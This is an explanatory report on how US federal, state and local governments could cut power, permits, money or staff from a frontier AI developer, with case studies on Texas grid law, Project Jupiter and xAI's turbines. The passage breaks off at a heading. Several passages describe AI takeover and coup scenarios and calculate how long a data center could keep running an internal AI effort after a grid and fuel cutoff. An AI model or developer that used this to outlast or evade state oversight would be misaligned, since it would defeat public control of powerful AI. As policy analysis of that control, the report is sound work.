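# Physical and coercive chokepoints a state holds over a domestic AI developer

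## What a chokepoint is and what an AI company depends on

Governments control many of the things an artificial intelligence (AI) company needs, including electricity, building land, imported chips, network links, banks and courts. They can also arrest the people who run it. If a company had AI that was better than any human expert, could its own government still stop it? The United States has already used such powers on its own AI companies. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, a model by the San Francisco company Anthropic. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes the episode as perhaps the first real test of who decides on a model's release.

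A chokepoint is something that a company cannot do without for long and that a government can cut off or take over. Office space is a poor chokepoint because Anthropic, for example, could keep working from its employees' homes. The published mathematics behind Anthropic's models is not a chokepoint because, although the company needs it, no government can withdraw it. The host government is the government of the country where a company has its headquarters and most of its data centers. The term covers all levels of government, from a county that can refuse a building permit to the president.

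A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Superhuman AI is AI that does nearly all intellectual work better than the best human experts. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal uses a related term, superintelligence, for a hypothetical AI that surpasses human intelligence in all fields. Segal writes that it could arrive within three to five years if models keep improving as many lab leaders expect. Other researchers doubt that models will keep improving in this way.

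The short run begins when a company has superhuman AI and ends when it could supply its own power, chips and protection. No one knows how long that would last. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database that the research group builds from satellite images and permits, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Chip factories usually take longer. Both timings are from projects planned mostly by people.

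### What a frontier developer is made of

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* lists four things an AI company would have to take with it to become independent of Washington: its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. Most of these are physically hard to move or controlled by someone else, so relocating the company would be harder than relocating software.

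The chips are in a few very large data centers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee with about 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with about 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI works partly from visible cooling equipment, and about one estimate in five misses the true value by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top three could easily be wrong, but the scale is hardly in doubt. These figures exclude cooling, for which Epoch AI adds a fifth by default for the big cloud companies. That would bring New Carlisle's peak demand to about 1,240 megawatts. A load of that size depends on substations and high-voltage lines,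 or on an adjacent power plant, and nobody can hide it. The concentration is also growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

AI developers often do not own the data centers they use. Anthropic, for example, uses the older Colossus 1, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had to disclose how much computing it rents. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports $637 billion of computing commitments, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion. Payments to SpaceX alone could reach $3.1 billion a month, under a contract that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply computing to Anthropic, hold stakes in it, compete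 with it, and run the online marketplaces through which it earned nearly half of its revenue in the first half of 2026. A government can therefore put pressure on Anthropic without dealing with it directly, by giving an order to three or four American companies that rent it computing and have a great deal of other business to protect.

Cloud providers have bargaining power of their own. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, highlights Anthropic's admission that it has sought more capacity than cloud providers were willing to supply. Anthropic also warns investors that if it fails to meet certain obligations, it could default on other agreements and lose access to essential resources. One equipment lease commits it to about $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Government action against one part of the company can therefore disrupt other parts through its contracts.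 Google is less exposed in this respect because it owns data centers and designs its own AI chips, but it draws on the same power grids and relies on foreign factories to make the chips.

Leading AI companies have small staffs for their importance. Anthropic has around 3,000 employees, according to an organization chart that The Information updated in May 2026 (Palazzolo, *Anthropic*). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tetley (2026). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $3.15 billion on personnel. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* calls frontier developers "fairly thin wrappers around available compute" (computing capacity). That is a fair description of where the money goes, but it understates how much the company depends on its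 staff. Spread over 3,000 people, the personnel bill comes to about $1 million each in six months. The true figure is probably somewhat lower because the headcount was rising, but spending on this scale suggests that the staff are hard to replace.

The company is also a legal person. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Delaware corporation with a San Francisco address. One share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust can elect most of the board. The government has on file the names of the few people whose decisions count.

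The last two dependencies are money and network links. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). Such holdings are entries in the books of banks and custodians, which must follow Treasury orders. The network links are fiber-optic cables that connect the data centers to one another, to staff and to customers.

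Of the things an AI company depends on, only its intellectual property is easy to move. The core of that property is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Developers mostly keep the sizes of their best models secret, but a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would take up two terabytes. It would fit on a handheld drive and could be sent over a ten-gigabit network link in under half an hour.

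Running the model takes much more hardware than storing it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single working copy of this model would need about 25 H100s. In June 2025 New Carlisle already had the computing power of about 300,000. Someone who fled with the drive would have the model but almost none of the computing power needed to use it at that scale. Chips and power can't be copied as the model can. A chip moved to another site is lost to the first, and a megawatt used at one site is unavailable to another. A government that shuts a data center therefore removes computing capacity but may leave the model untouched.

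### Training, serving and internal use

A frontier developer does three different things with its chips, and many government powers stop one of them and leave the others running.

To train a model, many thousands of chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights step by step. Customers don't see this process. A training run needs steady power, working links between the chips, and engineers to restart it when hardware fails.

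Serving means running a finished model for customers. Requests and answers travel over public networks to and from a data center. Serving brings in the revenue and involves the most contact with outside parties, including payment systems, cloud marketplaces, app stores, and customers who must themselves obey the law.

Internal use means running a model inside the company, for example to do AI research, without offering it to customers. It requires chips, power and a few people with access, but no buyers. Internal use is very important to Anthropic's stated plans. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the core business plan is "closing the loop", which means AI that improves AI, and that without it the company expects to lose to its rivals. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra considers a company that keeps its most advanced AI for its own use and doesn't sell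 it to anyone, including the government. Cotra would require AI companies to let anyone buy whatever model they use internally.

Whether a government power works depends on which of the company's activities the government wants to stop: serving customers, training models or using them internally. An order that bars customers from a model stops the company from serving it but leaves the weights intact. It also frees chips, which the company can use for training and internal work for as long as its money lasts. If the government fears AI research conducted in private at machine speed, such an order could bring that about. Halting deliveries of new chips lets all three activities continue on the chips already in place. Cutting the electricity to a site stops all three there, though the company may move its most important work to another site.

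### Comparing the powers

Four measures make it possible to compare a power cut with, say, a frozen bank account or an arrest.

Bite time is the time between a government's order and real harm to what the company is trying to do. It can differ enormously between orders that affect the same resource, such as money. Anthropic's operating expenses were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, or $2.8 billion a month. At that rate, the $131.7 billion it held at the end of June would have lasted nearly four years without any revenue. Its payments to SpaceX alone may soon exceed $2.8 billion a month, so the money would run out considerably sooner. Even so, an order that drove away every customer would probably take many months to exhaust the company's funds, whereas an order that froze its accounts could do harm by the next payday.

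A measure may stop training, serving, internal use, or some part of each. An order that halts serving within minutes has a short bite time if the company aims to sell, but hardly any effect if it aims to build a better model in private.

Reversibility is how easily the government, or a judge, can undo the measure. A grid operator can reconnect a site, but a government can't order a research team back together once its members have left for other employers. Redwood Research similarly argues that a government would find it hard to bring back companies that had left the country. Officials can act on weaker evidence if they can undo the measure, but a company that expects the measure to lapse may just wait for it to end.

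The last measure is how much using the power harms the government itself. Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier's products from government systems and from contractors' work on them. Segal points out that US forces were using Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran at the time. When a government relies on a company's AI for its own defense, damaging that company also harms the government.

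### Who holds the powers

The national executive can usually act first. Redwood Research argues that the US president can tighten export controls, which make it illegal to pass listed goods or technology to foreigners without a license. It argues that the president can also declare an emergency and use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to block transactions with a foreign interest. The president can take either step without a vote in Congress, but would need one to take over the company's property, because the parts of the Defense Production Act that might have permitted a takeover have expired.

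Regulators work more slowly, mostly through inquiries, conditions and fines. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent Anthropic a demand for information in October 2026. States regulate much of what keeps a data center running. State utility commissions oversee retail electricity service and state agencies issue air permits for gas turbines, so the three largest sites alone involve officials in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas. Counties and towns decide on zoning. Their powers mainly affect buildings that do not exist yet, so they have strong leverage over a company that must keep growing but little over one that already has what it needs.

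A court can help the government by ordering a company to stop or jailing an executive who disobeys, or hinder it by suspending the government's own order. The host government is made up of many offices that may want different things. A county that depends on a data center's taxes, for example, has little reason to help a president close it. China's offices are more coordinated. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing has far more coercive leverage over private firms, through party channels, security reviews, model registration and the allocation of computing power, and therefore has less need to seize a developer outright.

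Private companies can also help a state exert control over an AI developer. Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted US officials to the suspected weakness in Fable 5, and The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators".

All these powers rest on law. An official issues an order, and others have a legal duty to obey it. The utility cuts the power or the bank blocks the account without police involvement. If somebody refuses, the state can still use force, such as by sending marshals or by posting soldiers at a substation. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) cites the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly over the legitimate use of force, and power as the probability that an actor can carry out its will despite resistance. A legitimate order may still fail if someone resists it. The paper also notes an exception to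 the state's monopoly, the British East India Company, which had a private army and collected taxes. No frontier developer has an army. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* argues that the nation-state must keep its monopoly on force, and treats the Pentagon's conflict with Anthropic as inevitable.

A legal order needs a statute behind it, and a judge may suspend it if the company's brief is persuasive enough. Officials who use force do not wait for a judge to rule, and a brief cannot restore electricity that has been cut off. But officials who act without legal grounds need subordinates who will carry out instructions that may be crimes, and they cannot count on banks, utilities and cloud companies to cooperate quietly.

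### Two views of the outcome

On one view, the state keeps the upper hand over a frontier AI developer because officials can reach almost everything the company runs on. Redwood Research argues this for the case of a company that tries to leave, where officials can freeze its money, stop it from moving its chips and arrest its leaders. On the forum LessWrong, testdrivenzen adds that people who expect an AI company to decide the world's future treat governments as background and do not explain why governments would let it happen.

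Cotra sets out the opposing view that a company only a few months ahead of its rivals could turn that lead into AI so superior that the police and the army would depend on it for their own protection. On this view, the company could instead keep the AI to itself and develop weapons that threaten the US military. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* likewise warns that a few company executives or government officials could gain exclusive access to AI that surpasses human experts in weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack.

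## Cutting or limiting a data center's electricity

Cutting off all of a data center's electricity stops it within minutes, faster than most other measures. But several parties handle the electricity before it reaches the chips, and most of those who could cut it off have legal authority to do so only for reasons unrelated to AI.

### From the power plant to the chip

High-voltage lines carry electricity from a power plant, often gas-fired, to a substation near the data center, where transformers lower the voltage. A meter there marks the end of the grid, and the data center's own switchgear then divides the supply among the buildings. If the supply fails, batteries power the data center for the first minutes while backup generators start.

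| Where someone can stop the power | Who controls that point | Legal ground | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel supply | Pipeline company or fuel distributor | Supply contract, pipeline regulation, emergency order | Hours to days |
| Power plant | Plant owner, on the grid operator's instructions | Plant permit, emergency order | Minutes, but other plants fill the gap |
| High-voltage lines | Grid operator and the lines' owner | Federal transmission rules, or state law in Texas | Minutes |
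| Breaker at the site's substation | Local utility | State utility law, service contract | Seconds to minutes |
| Equipment on the site | Data center operator | Court order, or search and seizure | As long as it takes to get in |

The breaker is the most useful of these to a government because a utility can open it remotely without cutting power to the neighbors.

The three largest sites depend on three different grid authorities. New Carlisle is in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, and buys its power under Indiana law. Abilene is on the grid of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which lies entirely within Texas and is exempt from most federal regulation. Memphis buys its grid power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation whose board the president appoints. The White House therefore has its most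 direct means of cutting grid power in Memphis, though much of the computing there runs on Musk's own gas turbines.

### Refusing a new connection

Interconnection is the approval and equipment that link a large electricity user to the grid. Refusing it doesn't affect data centers that are already running. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a study by the research firm Cleanview, Thomas reports that connecting a data center in the busiest part of Virginia already takes up to seven years. Most of that delay comes from a shortage of lines and equipment, but a utility can also refuse new customers. AEP Ohio signed no new data center agreements from March 2023 to July 2025 while it studied how to serve them.

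That moratorium lasted 28 months. The largest site's computing power doubles every seven months, so a developer held at its present size for that long would miss four doublings and end up with a sixteenth of the leader's capacity. It could make up some of the difference by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. But such a limit would have little effect on a company that already had superhuman AI and needed to use it for only a few months.

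Grid authorities also have limited freedom to refuse large users. RTO Insider reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, denied a complaint that sought to establish the authority of the grid operator PJM to turn them away. Texas has threatened to deny grid access to projects that withhold information from a state audit (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). But the state also wants the business, and its utility commission dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

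### The Texas shut-off law

Texas has gone furthest in preparing to disconnect data centers that are already running. During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, millions of households lost power and at least 246 people died while some industrial sites kept power, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. In June 2025 Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 (SB 6), which the press called a "kill switch" law.

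The main shut-off rule, in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, requires utilities to be able to make large customers reduce or stop their electricity use during firm load shed. This is the last stage of a grid emergency, when the grid operator orders utilities to cut customers off to prevent a collapse. Any equipment needed for this must be in place before the customer connects. The rule covers data centers and other large customers that take power at transmission voltage and connected after December 31, 2025, but exempts critical industrial sites and gas facilities.

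SB 6 sets no minimum size for the loads covered by its shut-off rule, although Utility Dive reports a threshold of 75 megawatts (MW), which applies to most of the law's other rules. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, a law firm's summary, likewise describes the shut-off rule as covering all non-critical loads that meet the voltage and date conditions.

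A second provision applies earlier in an emergency, to new or expanded sites above 75 MW that have backup generation to meet at least half their demand. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it can have the utility tell these sites to run their generators or cut their use. Data center companies lobbied for 24 hours' notice before any shut-off, but got it only in a separate voluntary program that pays participants to reduce their demand.

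### The wind farm case

SB 6 also covers new data centers that share a grid connection with an existing power plant. ERCOT has 120 days to study such a plan, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas then has 60 days to approve it, reject it or attach conditions. The first big test was Docket 59220, which the law firm White & Case describes in detail in *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*.

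In January 2026 the owner of Goodnight Wind, a 265.5 MW wind farm, and the developer Crusoe asked to put a 260 MW AI data center, Load Two, behind the wind farm's connection. Crusoe was developing Load Two with Google. One meter would record only the difference between what the data center used and what the wind farm produced. Another Crusoe data center, the 265 MW Load One, already had approval at the same connection, on condition that 265.5 MW of demand could go offline within 30 minutes in an emergency. ERCOT wanted Load Two to shut off fully as well, which would bring the combined obligation to 525.5 MW, about twice what the wind farm can produce.

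The companies called this double-counting. They argued that the law let the commission make up only for the generation the grid loses when a data center takes a plant's output. The wind farm could never deliver more than 265.5 MW, and Load One's obligation already covered that amount.

The commission replied that the wind farm's power would go to whichever data center was still running. Suppose the wind farm is producing 200 MW when an emergency begins. If only Load One shuts off, Load Two uses all 200 MW and draws another 60 MW from the grid, so none of the wind farm's power reaches other customers. If both shut off, all 200 MW goes to the grid.

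The companies had a reasonable point about the physics. If Load Two were a few miles away with its own connection, the wind farm would send out 200 MW, Load Two would take 260, and the grid would again be 60 MW short. The underlying disagreement was over how much a data center should give up in exchange for sharing a power plant's connection. ERCOT warned that developers could pair huge data centers with token generators and leave most of the demand outside its control, while more than 233 gigawatts (GW) of large loads were waiting to connect.

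Crusoe also argued that a 30-minute shutdown could break hardware across its server clusters and destroy data. The commission didn't accept this as a reason for an exemption, because it considered the risk a commercial trade-off the company had chosen for a faster connection.

The order of July 24, 2026 requires Load Two to disconnect fully from the ERCOT system within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without payment. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' warning "when practicable". If necessary, a physical breaker will cut the connection, according to Construction Dive. The data center may not join any program that pays customers to reduce demand. The conditions also bind future owners. The owners must apply for a review after three to five years.

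A data center with backup power can keep computing after it is disconnected from the grid. In two earlier cases, ERCOT let data centers switch to backup power instead of reducing their use, according to *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Chris Talley of the company GridTracker wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by Construction Dive that sharing a plant's connection in Texas now "essentially requires full backup capacity". If he is right, the commission's order will push developers to build the equipment that would let them keep computing through a cutoff.

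### Using an emergency power as a punishment

Texas could not lawfully use these provisions to punish a company for refusing to hand over its model. The shut-off rule applies only during firm load shed, and the backup rule applies only after ERCOT has used up its market reserves. The commission may set conditions on a shared connection only "as necessary to maintain system reliability". If the governor asked ERCOT to disconnect one company when there was no shortage, the grid's records would show that there was none. The company could ask a judge to restore the power, and would probably succeed.

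The judge might still act too late to prevent the damage, because a cutoff takes half an hour and even an urgent hearing usually takes longer to arrange. The government would need help from staff at ERCOT's control room or the utility, who would know that no emergency existed. Their reluctance to cut the power may protect the company more than the court does in the first few hours.

Officials could instead wait for a real emergency and apply the rules strictly. That would be lawful but would not achieve much, because such emergencies may take up only a few hours a year, as Chris Crosby, who runs the data center builder Compass, told Inside Climate News. The reviews of shared connections give the commission more lasting influence, because a company that expects to need a favorable ruling has a reason to cooperate. Utilities can also generally disconnect a customer who doesn't pay, so freezing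 the company's bank accounts could eventually give its utility a lawful reason to cut its power.

A legislature could also pass a law letting officials disconnect a data center because of what its AI was doing. Texas could apply such a law easily, because the breakers, procedures and 30-minute drills would already exist under SB 6.

### The federal position

The federal government has spent 2026 trying to connect data centers faster. The Energy Secretary asked for action on large loads in October 2025, according to FERC's (2026) order to PJM. On June 18, 2026, FERC gave the six regional grid operators it regulates 60 days to defend their rules for large electricity users or propose better ones. It wanted quicker studies, fair sharing of costs, and new kinds of service for customers that can reduce their use. ERCOT was not among the six. The orders changed no tariff and prescribed no rules,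 according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

PJM had proposed something close to the Texas system. New data centers could connect without bringing new generation if they agreed to lose power first when supply ran short (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026). FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The decision leaves the matter largely to the states (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026).

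FERC claims exclusive authority over parts of the process that gives large users transmission service, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development*. But FERC's October ruling suggests that this authority would be hard to use against one company. If a rule for a whole class of data centers may be discriminatory, a rule aimed at Anthropic or OpenAI alone would be much harder to defend.

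The grid operator PJM can interrupt service to customers who have agreed to interruptions. FERC has required it to offer non-firm transmission service to data centers that share a site with a power plant (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions*, 2026). PJM may withdraw non-firm service when the network is short of capacity.

The grid operators filed their main proposals on November 16. PJM offered to study new power plants and new large users together in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, bring-your-own-capacity rules and cost transparency (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). These proposals cover how data centers get connected and who pays, so none would let the federal government cut off a particular company's electricity.

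The Energy Department has stronger powers in an emergency. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets it order power companies, without a hearing, to generate, deliver or transmit electricity as it judges best during a war or an electricity emergency. In 2025 it used this section to keep coal plants open past their planned closing dates. The section was written to get power to people who need it and does not mention disconnecting a customer. The department could try to cut off a data center by ordering a utility to send the power elsewhere, but it would have to show that an emergency existed.

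Section 215A of the same act is more relevant to a dangerous AI. If the president identifies a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack on the power system, the Energy Secretary can give orders to owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure for 15 days at a time. Whether a data center counts as such a user is an open legal question. The government would have a much better case for cutting a company's power if the company's AI were attacking the grid than if the company were only disobeying officials.

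### Generating power on the site

A company can avoid grid orders by generating its own electricity behind the meter, meaning on its side of the grid connection or with no grid connection at all. But a site whose circuits connect to a plant that exports power is still legally part of the grid, even if the site never imports any. Only a site that has no operating connection to the grid, or that can open its own breaker and run alone, is independent of the grid operator.

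Few data centers have much of this power yet. Thomas counts 59 that plan about 90 GW in total. Only about 2 GW was operating in mid-2026, at four projects: Musk's two Colossus sites had 1,498 MW, Abilene had 360 MW, and a site in Sterling, Virginia, had 132 MW. Another 36% of the planned capacity had permits, and 60% existed only as announcements or early plans.

Operating on-site generation may grow quickly. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding equipment orders for AI sites, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. They expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of computing hardware by the end of 2026. OpenAI was about to open an off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1.4 GW of computing hardware and more than 500 gas engines. Anthropic's main Texas campus is due to have over 1.5 GW of off-grid generation. Thomas is more cautious and estimates total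 operating capacity at 5 to 13 GW at the end of 2027, partly because permits and pipeline approvals have delayed several projects.

Most of these plants burn gas or feed it to fuel cells, so their owners have replaced one outside supplier with another. One Texas campus has a contract for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, which Holbrook and colleagues calculate is enough for about 750 MW of engines. At that rate, a 1 GW plant needs about 200 million cubic feet a day. Storing more than a small reserve on site is impractical, so the plant depends on a continuous supply, which the pipeline company can stop by closing a valve.

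The reliability of a data center's gas supply also depends on its contract. A customer with firm service has a right to gas up to a maximum daily quantity at a named delivery point, while the pipeline company may cut off interruptible service when capacity runs short. Holbrook and colleagues say that one pipeline typically isn't enough. Operators can add a second pipeline, store liquefied gas or bring in compressed gas by truck, but the government can also order the suppliers of any of these to stop.

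On-site plants are also harder to run than a grid connection. At Colossus 1, the chips' power demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second and strained the turbine shafts, so the company installed 150 MW of batteries. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* reports that a small off-grid site in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours and had to run on diesel. Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, but they supply so little extra current during a short circuit that ordinary breakers may fail to trip. Holbrook and colleagues describe this as a serious obstacle to a fully renewable off-grid site.

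### How long backup fuel lasts

A site that has lost both the grid and its gas supply must run on what it has stored. The calculation is simple:

hours of backup = stored fuel energy ÷ load

A large generator gets about 3.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a liter of diesel. A 300 MW data center uses 300,000 kilowatt-hours an hour at full load, so running it on diesel would take about 81,000 liters an hour. Two days would take 3.9 million liters, or about 130 tanker trucks of 30,000 liters. After that, the site would need another truck about every 22 minutes. The same amount of fuel would last less than 12 hours at New Carlisle, which has an estimated peak demand of 1,240 MW.

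These figures assume the operator keeps every chip running. If the operator of the 300 MW site shut down everything except 30 MW of its most important work, the two-day store would last 20 days. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 chip, including its share of servers and cooling, 30 MW would power around 21,000 chips. That is enough to run more than 800 copies of the trillion-weight model described earlier, each able to handle many tasks at once.

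A power cut would stop large training runs and most service to customers at a data center long before it stopped a small internal research effort. Blocking fuel deliveries to the backup generators would not affect that effort for almost three weeks. Officials who could not wait that long would have to enter the site and turn off the generators.

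## Land, permits and physical possession of the buildings

Before a large data center can open, local, state and sometimes federal agencies have to approve its land, buildings, emissions, water and fuel supply. Most of them have little power over the site once it is running. A government that wants to shut it down then has to send people onto the site, usually with a warrant.

### The approvals

The order below is typical for the United States, though developers pursue several approvals at once and the times vary widely.

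| Approval | Who grants it | Typical time | After the site opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City council or county board | 3 to 12 months | A later ban usually spares existing sites |
| Environmental review | Federal agency, if the project needs its permission, land or money; some states have their own | Up to 1 year for a short assessment, 2 for a full statement | Opponents may still challenge the decision in court |
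| Air permit | State or local air agency, under federal rules | A few months for small sources, a year or more for large ones | The agency can revoke it |
| Water | State water office or local utility | Months to years | The supplier can cut deliveries in a shortage |
| Gas pipeline | FERC for lines between states, usually a state agency for others | 1 to 2 years | Regulators rarely withdraw approval |
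| Building permit | City or county | 1 to 6 months, often in stages | Covers construction only |
| Certificate of occupancy | Building inspector and fire marshal | Days to weeks after the final inspection | Officials can revoke it if the building is unsafe |

If a county bans data centers after one has opened, American law generally lets the existing one keep operating, although its owner may be unable to expand it. A fire marshal, however, can order everyone out the same day after finding an imminent danger, such as faulty batteries. The hazard has to be real, because the company can ask a judge to review the evidence.

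Air permits matter most at sites that make their own electricity. A data center on grid power usually burns fuel only in its backup generators, while one that runs on gas turbines depends on its air permit constantly. A company that leaves the grid to avoid the grid operator's orders therefore gives an air regulator more power over it. Section 303 of the Clean Air Act also gives the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) emergency power when pollution presents an imminent and substantial danger to health. The agency can ask a court to stop the pollution immediately, or issue its own order for up to 60 days if a court would be too slow.

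### The New Mexico pipeline

Project Jupiter is a data center campus that OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle are developing in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. It is part of Stargate, a data center program that the Trump administration supports. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) puts the campus's planned power demand at 2.45 GW, about twice New Carlisle's estimated peak. A new pipeline, less than 18 miles long, would bring gas to fuel cells on the site, which would turn it into electricity.

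The Project Jupiter pipeline's route crosses state trust land, where one elected official, Land Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard, decides who may build. She refused permission in March 2026 and again on July 15. The second time, she cited the small revenue for the state and environmental concerns, according to *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (D'Ammassa, 2026). In August, the pipeline company postponed the start of service from August 15, 2026 to February 1, 2027, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026).

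Other parts of the state government both helped and delayed the project. Critics cited in *How a law to allow microgrids made way* (Guzmán, 2026) say the legislature had already let the project avoid public regulation through a last-minute amendment to a law on microgrids, which are small local power systems. The state supreme court then paused a well-water permit and the proposed air permit after environmental groups petitioned (Brown, 2026, *New Mexico pressed pause*). In September the court voted unanimously to let the air permit process resume (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*).

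In October the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, challenged FERC's environmental assessment of the pipeline because it left out the data center's own emissions. *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review* (Bowling, 2026) quotes his argument that the pipeline exists only to fuel Project Jupiter and that the project can't function without it. The same month, the press published emails in which state officials discussed independent modeling that predicted more pollution than the developers had. Oracle responded by promising to cut emissions by more than 30%, according to Heatmap's *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026). By November the state and the developers were jointly asking to delay the air permit hearing, as described in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026). Buildings that were already up had no power.

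Oracle has considered trucking in gas. Nexithon Technologies, citing a Bloomberg report, says this costs about four times as much as pipeline gas. Trucks could probably supply only part of the site. The pipeline would carry up to 400 million cubic feet a day, while a large trailer of compressed gas holds roughly half a million cubic feet. Matching the pipeline would therefore take about 800 deliveries a day, or about one every two minutes.

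The federal government may still win this dispute. A company with a FERC certificate for a pipeline can ask a court to let it take the land it needs if it pays for it. In *PennEast Pipeline v. New Jersey* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this includes land owned by a state. If FERC approves the line, Garcia Richard's refusals may only have delayed it. The largest site's computing power doubles in seven months, and the delay of five and a half months is most of that time. Garcia Richard's stated reasons were water, emissions and money, and nobody in the state government was trying to control AI.

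### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, has run large gas turbines for months without air permits. In Memphis, it installed turbines at Colossus 1 before obtaining a county permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The turbines for Colossus 2 are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, under a different regulator. That regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it needed no permit because each turbine sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months.

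The number of turbines in Southaven grew from 18 in summer 2025 to 57 by June 2026, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued under a Clean Air Act provision that lets private citizens take polluters to court. Its complaint counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW. The plaintiffs want the court to stop xAI from running the turbines until it has permits.

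In June the Justice Department intervened on xAI's behalf in the NAACP's lawsuit over gas turbines at the company's data center, and the Defense Department called the data center critical to national security. The Defense Department also revealed that it had used Grok, xAI's model, to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war, according to DiGangi's *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (2026). On October 19 the district court ruled that the government had no right to dismiss the case on its own, according to the NAACP's lawyers in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that four days later the Justice Department filed a complaint asking the court to declare that the suit could not proceed over its objection.

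On October 30 Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit. She found that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's view did not bind the court (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The ruling let the case continue but did not order xAI to turn off any turbines, and they were still powering the data center more than a year after the first ones started.

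The possible fines are unlikely to change that. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted one violation per turbine per day, the fines for 57 turbines would total about $213 million a month. Anthropic's rent alone could bring SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, so SpaceX could afford even the maximum fine, but an order to shut the turbines down would hurt it far more.

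The ruling could matter more if relations between Musk and Washington soured. A hostile administration could drop its support for xAI and have the EPA seek a shutdown, and xAI could not rely on Mississippi's exemption. A company that builds first and gets permits later gives officials a lawful reason to act against it, which they can use or ignore.

### Pausing new projects

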